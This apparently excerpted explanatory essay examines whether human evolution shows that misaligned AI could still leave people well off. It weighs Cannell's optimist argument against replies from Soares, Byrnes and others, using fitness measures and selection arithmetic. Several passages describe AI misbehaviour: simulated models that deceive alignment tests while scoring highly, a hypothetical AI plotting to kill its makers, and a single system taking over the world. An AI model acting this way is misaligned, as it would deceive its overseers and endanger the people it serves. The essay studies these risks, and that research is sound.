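For alleles that affect when people have children, the population's growth rate can determine the direction of selection, as it did for the fast-living and slow-living types in Smith and colleagues' example. An early birth counts for more in a growing population because the population is smaller at that point, so the child makes up a larger share of it than a child born later would.

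An allele that gave people 10 per cent more children but delayed those births by ten years would increase its share of the gene pool in a population of constant size. Since 1950, however, the world's population has grown by an average of about 1.6 per cent a year, or 17 per cent in ten years. At that rate, the delay would outweigh the extra children, and the allele would lose about 6 per cent of its share each generation. In a shrinking population, the delay would be an advantage.

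The way luck affects family size has changed too. In 40 developed countries, van Daalen and Caswell separated chance differences in how long women lived from chance differences in how many children they had while alive. As life expectancy rose, chance differences in childbearing went from about half of this variation to about 99 per cent. Where nearly every child survives to adulthood, an allele can become only slightly more common by preventing early deaths, so selection must act mainly through whether, when and how often people have children.

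## How the optimist argument about AI changes with the measure

Whether people choose to have children is also where the dispute about AI began. Soares cited contraception as a sign that human minds don't aim at what selection favoured, and Cannell replied that the population is enormous anyway. Cannell's argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection built human minds by favouring whatever raised a certain score.
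2. Those minds became powerful enough to remake the world, and mostly used their power to pursue other things.
3. The score is very high today all the same.
4. A mind can therefore pursue something other than its score without ruining the score.
5. AI development resembles human evolution closely enough that AI systems with slightly wrong aims will probably still leave people well off.

The optimist argument works only if selection favoured what the measure counts and humans have done well by that measure. None of the five measures below clearly meets both conditions.

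| Measure | Success | Failure | How humans fare | Counterpart in AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species headcount | a large or growing population | extinction | 8.2 billion, over ten thousand times a typical great ape species | people are still alive |
| Copies of human alleles | many copies | no copies | about 16.4 billion copies at most loci | the total amount of what people value |
| Allele frequency within humanity | an allele gains on its rivals | an allele loses to its rivals | no score for humanity, only for particular alleles | which AI traits spread at the expense of others |
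| Individuals' reproduction against what they could achieve | close to the most they could manage | far below it | most people are far below it | how much an AI does for people, out of what it could do |
| Humans' share among species | a rising share | a falling share | over 99.9% of great apes, but a quarter of people and chickens combined | people's share of resources and power alongside AI systems |

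### What follows from each measure

Humans have certainly done well by population size, but selection raises population size under some conditions and lowers it under others. The only remaining support for the optimist argument is that there has been no catastrophe so far. This is a single case, and nobody would be here to discuss it if it had gone the other way. Even ignoring that problem, one survival is weak evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a risk starting from no knowledge of it, gives a one in three chance that the next trial fails if the only trial so far was survived.

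When Cannell turns to AI, he also changes the measure from population size to whatever humans value. Population size would be a poor guide to that, since eight billion people could live miserably under AI systems that ignored their wishes.

Counting copies gives much the same result as headcount for a living species, but it can give a very different one for an extinct species. In The Conversation's *8 billion people* (2022), the palaeobiologist Matthew Wills treats the size of the human population as a success to explain. He also estimates that there is at least 500 times as much Neanderthal DNA today as when the Neanderthals died out. He assumes that it makes up 1 per cent of the average person's DNA, which across eight billion people is as much as 80 million Neanderthals would carry, so his figure implies that about 160,000 were alive at the end. There is more Neanderthal DNA now than ever,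 even though no Neanderthals are left. The AI counterpart would be a future with a great deal of something people value, such as music, but no people.

Allele frequency describes what selection favours much better, but it doesn't measure how well humanity as a whole has done. It can show whether selection is still operating, and evidence from ancient DNA and from Iceland suggests that it is. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre compared this selection with the tests that developers use day to day to decide which changes to an AI system to keep. A system can become very good at passing such tests without acquiring humanity's wider aims. For example, TekhneMakre expected that an AI trained to imitate people would eventually become so capable that it pursued something other than imitation.

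People have far fewer children than they could. By the earlier estimate, a man donating through a sperm bank with a limit of 75 families would have about 105 children, so a father of two has about 2 per cent of that. Not every man could do this at once, but many couples could have larger families. Women worldwide have an average of about 2.3 children, roughly 30 per cent of the Hutterite figure of 7.5. An AI that fell short to the same degree would do some good for people but use most of its abilities for something else.

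Measured by relative share, humans seem to do very well against other species, but they could do badly if AI systems also count as competitors. If eight trillion AI systems were running, people would make up 0.1 per cent of the total even if nobody had died. The other great apes are already in a similar position relative to people.

### Does every reasonable measure agree?

In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell wrote that his argument needs only a measure by which human history to date isn't a failure. The essay itself makes a stronger claim, likening human success to "the positive singularity of our wildest dreams", a wonderful future brought about by advanced AI.

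The weak version of the optimist argument is true on every measure in the table, because humans never score zero. But it is also true of every living species, so it provides little evidence about whether intelligence turned out well. The strong version fails when fitness is measured by how much individuals reproduce compared with how much they could.

Cannell defends the strong version partly by definition. He told readers that they had deluded themselves if their metric made humans a failure, and warned them to distrust any definition of peak fitness that did not pick out the species now sitting on "a giant heap of utility". If measures count as reasonable only when they give this result, all reasonable measures will necessarily agree.

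Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also works on neuroscience, raised a different problem in the same comments. He compared several scores that evolution might have been maximising: copies of genes in DNA molecules, copies in DNA or in accurate computer simulations, and copies in any format that works like DNA. The history of life so far fits all three equally well, along with infinitely many others. If people moved their minds onto computers, some scores would be high and others zero.

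Byrnes told Cannell that choosing between the measures requires an argument about which one most resembles AI alignment, and that Cannell had instead relied on intuitions about what was reasonable. A researcher writing as TurnTrout made a similar complaint about Soares, who had asked parents whether they cared that their children had genomes. TurnTrout thought the question was irrelevant because the history of selection doesn't settle whether the fitness score refers to genomes or to the information in them. The ambiguity is therefore a problem for both sides, and measures that agree today may not agree after a large technological change.

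### How bad a failure has to be

After a long exchange, Cannell and one of his readers discovered that they had been using the word "failure" differently. The reader described two possible worlds. In one, the drives that evolution gave people raise their fitness only while people have limited power and live in surroundings like those of their ancestors. In the other, the drives keep raising fitness however much people change the world. The reader thought we probably live in the first world and called this a failure to align humanity robustly.

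Cannell replied that even the first world would be a partial success if it ended with a reasonable population, perhaps only millions, living in biological bodies or detailed simulations. He counted only extinction or near-extinction as failure.

The reader then guessed that a future in which people controlled advanced AI would reach about 1 per cent of the highest score available to evolution. By analogy, a future shaped by AI might reach about 1 per cent of what it could offer people. Cannell accepted that they might now disagree only about terminology. He doubted that maximum values mean much, and pointed out that people usually warn that AI will kill everyone, not that it will keep people below 1 per cent of the maximum.

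This is a fair reply to people who predict extinction, but it doesn't address Soares's other claim, that a future run by an AI that valued goodness the way people value genetic fitness would not be particularly good. The figure of 1 per cent is also hard to judge without knowing the total. If the economy grew 10,000-fold and people kept 1 per cent of it, their share would fall by 99 per cent, but they would have 100 times as much in total as they have today.

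Another exchange under the essay was about whose success to measure. When early microbes began to photosynthesise, the oxygen they released killed much of the life on Earth. One commenter asked whether this was a catastrophic failure for evolution. Another said it was, because most lineages alive at the time died out. The reply was that a dip followed by a great increase in diversity and complexity is hardly catastrophic. That may be a sensible view of life as a whole, but in the AI case people would be in the position of the microbes that the oxygen killed.

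### Plans to leave biology

TekhneMakre and several commenters expected the human score to collapse later, because many people interested in the subject hope to replace their biological bodies with something better. TekhneMakre thought that growth from technology is hiding the mismatch for now, and that people will stop multiplying DNA once they have enough power to do as they like.

Cannell called this circular because it assumes the human case will end in disaster, then uses that case as evidence that AI will be disastrous. He wanted to count only what has already happened, and objected even to TekhneMakre's remark that technology had "temporarily" increased the number of DNA copies.

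The objection works against anyone who says that humans are a failure because AI is about to kill them, but it is weaker against evidence about what people want. TekhneMakre replied that stated and felt intentions are historical evidence about intentions. A commenter gave the example of a tool that reads an AI's internal states and shows it plotting to kill its makers, which would be strong evidence while the makers were still alive. Cannell agreed that this observation would count and said that only a prediction of the killing would not. By the same rule, people's present wish to leave biology is evidence about their aims, even though its effect on the number of DNA copies is still a prediction.

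This isn't very good evidence, though. The commenter who relied on it most was thinking of acquaintances and people involved in AI, and conceded that they might not represent humanity. Cannell compared their opinions to what people in 1900 would have told us about 2023. He himself hoped for "some decoupling eventually" from the rule to be fruitful and multiply, but was about to have a child, for reasons he could not fully explain.

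Leaving biology would reduce humanity's score to zero only if the score counts DNA molecules. Cannell thought it should count the information in DNA instead. Computers could store that information, and simulations of our ancestors could multiply it enormously. His opponent replied that if "DNA" is defined broadly enough, almost any future would be a success for evolution.

Katja Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, uses the broadest meaning of natural selection. She argues that it favours whatever tends to exist, with or without genes, and finds humans "weirdly aligned" with it. An AI that had replaced people would also do well by this standard, as it would under general evolution.

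### Whether selection can keep up

Some of Cannell's readers expected selection to correct low birth rates. People who don't want children leave fewer descendants, so a later population should consist mostly of people who do. Others accepted this in principle but doubted that selection has enough time. One wrote that it doesn't help to say the training loop is still running when the loop has produced something smarter than itself that wants other things and changes much faster.

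In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) roughly estimates how much faster culture advances than biological evolution. Evolution makes one update per generation. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn enters their culture permanently, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast.

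The equation for allele frequency supports the doubters. Suppose that an allele makes people want children and gives its carriers a 10 per cent advantage, which is very strong selection. Its frequency would take 46 generations, or about 1,150 years, to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. In the ten generations or so since the Industrial Revolution began, it would have reached only about 22 per cent. Even strong selection can therefore do little to keep people's aims in line with reproduction while technology changes.

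A commenter who expected selection to prevail eventually argued that it applies to AI systems and space-faring civilisations as much as to animals. The reply was that selection among those would be a different process from biological evolution, so if it came to govern our descendants, they would already have escaped the process that produced us.

One reader pointed out that selection automatically restores the wish to have children, because people who want children leave more descendants, whereas nothing automatically draws AI systems towards human ethics. Cannell answered that ideas in technology also compete and spread. The transformer, the neural-network design behind most large language models, was widely copied because it worked, and engineers' values came from thousands of years of cultural evolution.

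Which ideas spread this way depends on what gets copied. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats AI models as a population that passes on training data, design features and training objectives, with alignment tests as the selection pressure. Most of the simulated strategies ended with deceptive models that scored highly but had little of the value the tests were meant to measure. Score, honesty and true value improved significantly only when better evaluators were combined with tests that adapt over time.

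In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), aligned AI systems compete with self-directed ones, and serving people reduces an aligned system's ability to replicate. Aligned systems may make humanity larger or more capable, but every AI lineage shares the benefit, so the aligned systems gain no advantage over their rivals. TekhneMakre's gene B disappears for the same reason. Alignment can persist if people specifically reward aligned systems or restore them after a setback.

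Some invented figures show how this could work. In a normal generation, self-directed systems multiply by 1.10 and aligned ones by 1.05. One generation in 20 is a disaster, after which people restore 80 per cent of the aligned systems and 20 per cent of the others. Over the 20 generations, aligned systems multiply by 2.0 and self-directed ones by only 1.2. If people are worse at telling the two kinds apart and restore half of the self-directed systems, those multiply by 3.1 and come to outnumber the aligned ones. Selection therefore favours alignment only as long as people can recognise it. The comparison doesn't depend on the number of people.

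### One system or many

In the dialogue with TekhneMakre, Cannell conceded that his analogy with the human species breaks down, and doom becomes more likely, if the first AI to pass some threshold of ability is likely to take over the world suddenly. He compared this to a single medieval person taking over the world by magic. He put the chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness at 50 to 90 per cent, and acknowledged that this was a scenario with a high probability of doom.

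The concession follows from his argument about averaging. In the earlier example, averaging over 10,000 people with equal power reduced their individual quirks from 1 to 0.01, a fifth of their shared tendency towards having descendants. If one of them holds half the power, the quirks shrink only to about 0.5, ten times the size of the tendency. The chance that the overall result favours having descendants is then about 54 per cent.

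Copying would cause a similar problem even without a takeover. Ten thousand instances of the same AI model share its quirks, so averaging over them does little to remove those quirks. A large population of AI systems is reassuring in Cannell's sense only if their faults are largely independent.

He thought a sudden takeover unlikely, because engineers pick out successful changes far more often than chance would, and he expected this to weed out many of the failures too. But Soares had described something close to a takeover, in which one team's AI "more-or-less singlehandedly threatens the entire world". In that case, Cannell's analogy gives little reason for optimism even if all its biological premises are correct. The disagreement is then about how AI will develop, and the human population doesn't help settle it.

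### What people want and what happens to them

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares set population size aside and asked readers to examine their own motives. He imagined an offer to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a more efficient mechanism for finding safe places with plenty of food, and to offset any resulting loss of attractiveness to partners. Soares would refuse this offer, though someone who cared only about genetic fitness would accept it. He also expected parents to go on loving children who gave up their genomes for silicon.

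Soares agreed that evolution can't want anything, so there is no fact about whether it "wanted" many descendants or many copies of a genome. He didn't find this reassuring, because a powerful AI might regard human wishes as equally incoherent. Such an AI might also satisfy its own version of goodness without producing anything people would recognise as good, much as contraception allows sex without children.

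His argument depends on small differences in aims becoming large ones when a mind has enough power. TurnTrout doubted that this happens in general. He imagined a copy of himself that also valued coffee, at $40 a month, and asked whether the two would become badly misaligned if one gained great power. The answer presumably depends on whether the difference is an extra taste that takes few resources to satisfy or a disagreement about what to do with everything else.

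Soares also anticipated the hopeful reply that AI systems might acquire niceness and fairness under pressures similar to those that gave them to people. On this view, AI systems will have limited minds and will live among others who treat them better if they can trust them. Soares called this wishful thinking about where human niceness came from, but left the argument for another time. The model of aligned and self-directed systems gives the hopeful reply some support, provided that people can direct their rewards accurately and the AI systems continue to need them.

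Yudkowsky and Soares brought the analogy to a wider audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. The fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", covers why an AI trained to be helpful would end up wanting the wrong things, according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4*. It also covers how natural selection differs from gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that developers use to train AI.

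The size of the human population isn't evidence against the chapter's title, which is a claim about wants, since people can be numerous and still want things other than descendants. It is more relevant to the book's title, a claim about what happens, and specifically to the step from wrong aims to extinction, because human aims diverged from fitness without driving the species extinct.

In *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*, a critic who thinks extinction is unlikely restates the core argument as the claim that things gain options as they become smarter, and that these options weaken earlier attempts to control them. This happened when people drifted away from having as many children as possible. On this account, there are eight billion people now, but most of the options have yet to arrive. That weakens the optimist's evidence, but it isn't evidence that extinction will happen.

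Transformer's *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on human superiority over animals but don't convincingly explain why people keep monkeys around when eliminating them might serve human aims better. This example is closer to the worry about AI than Cannell's in one respect, because monkeys, unlike natural selection, can suffer when people take over their habitat. It shows that a more capable species need not wipe out a weaker one. But many monkey species are in danger of extinction because people clear their forests, mostly without meaning them any harm, so the example gives little assurance that humans would survive more capable AI.

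### Four claims about learning

Byrnes thought Cannell and his critics were arguing about several things at once. In the comments on Cannell's essay, he separated four claims about a learning algorithm with a reward function X, which is an algorithm that reinforces whatever produces more of X.

He thought everyone could agree that the trained system will not necessarily want X explicitly. Most people have never heard of inclusive fitness, and many of those who have don't donate eggs or sperm. He thought they could also agree that a system could come to want X, because someone almost certainly knows what inclusive fitness is and wants to maximise it.

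The next claim concerns how likely the system is to fail catastrophically at achieving X if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. For AI, Byrnes understood Soares to put this at around 90 per cent but not much more, and to have a much higher overall estimate of doom for other reasons. Byrnes's own estimate was perhaps 50 per cent for the kind of algorithm he expected people to use, and he refused to give a figure for learning algorithms in general. He agreed with Cannell that humans today are clearly not failing catastrophically, but thought it too early to judge the future.

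The last claim Byrnes considers is that a system that wants something close to X will end up producing a lot of X. He thought this was true of some pairs of goals and spectacularly false of others, especially once a system can invent technology and reshape the world. Cannell's argument depends on this claim because he admits that brains pursue only a proxy for fitness.

In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight suggests dividing the problem again. Evolution gave people goals simpler than reproductive fitness, such as avoiding hunger or having fun. One question is how well those goals add up to fitness, and another is how well people were built to pursue them. Someone who eats too much ice cream is pursuing the goal of tasty food very effectively, so the problem lies in the choice of goal. Before drawing lessons for AI, an engineer would want to know whether the failure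 was in the choice of goals or in how well people were built to pursue them.

Cannell disputed even the claim that training on X need not produce an explicit desire for X. He thought that animals do want reproductive success, as far as their brains can represent it. He preferred to compare genetic evolution, which designs brains that then learn during a lifetime, with the technology industry, which designs AI systems that then learn during training. Byrnes agreed that learning within a lifetime resembles AI training much more than evolution does. He therefore thought the evolution analogy was useful mainly for answering people who believe misalignment is impossible, and was weak evidence either way about how likely misalignment is.

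### A designer in place of evolution

In January 2025, eight months before the book appeared, Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* offered a substitute for the evolutionary analogy. It imagines a demigod called Ev who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high inclusive fitness. She gave them brains that could learn and innate drives such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tested groups of them in Africa until each person's behaviour was close to the best for that person's own fitness, given everyone else's behaviour. She then left them alone until 2025.

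Ev finds people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and hormones to prevent the pregnancies she intended. They explore imaginary landscapes in video games instead of the country around them. She saw a few contraceptives and psychoactive plants during her tests, but Byrnes thinks the extent of these changes would astonish her.

Whether Ev would be pleased that there are eight billion people is the kind of question Byrnes calls "very stupid", because she is fictional and many different goals would have led her to build the same humans. A future of uploaded minds would be a disaster if she wanted copies of DNA, but it might delight her if she wanted something broader. His point is that she is surprised, and that AI developers could be similarly surprised by what their systems come to care about. This doesn't depend on choosing between headcount and allele frequency, and it doesn't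 show that the surprises would be bad.

Developers have an advantage over Ev because they can watch their systems while they run. They may also be able to teach an AI preferences about things that nobody can do yet. Byrnes takes this argument from Pope and another researcher, Beren Millidge, and illustrates it with his own firm objection to a super-plague, which he has no idea how to make. Such an objection would still apply after an AI learned how to make the plague.

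Byrnes takes supervision more seriously than testing before release. A system that keeps learning will meet options that no test included. He points out that he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and still has no idea what humanity will be like in the future. But supervision works only while people understand what the AI is doing well enough to object, and he doubts they will stay closely involved as AI systems start developing new ideas on their own.
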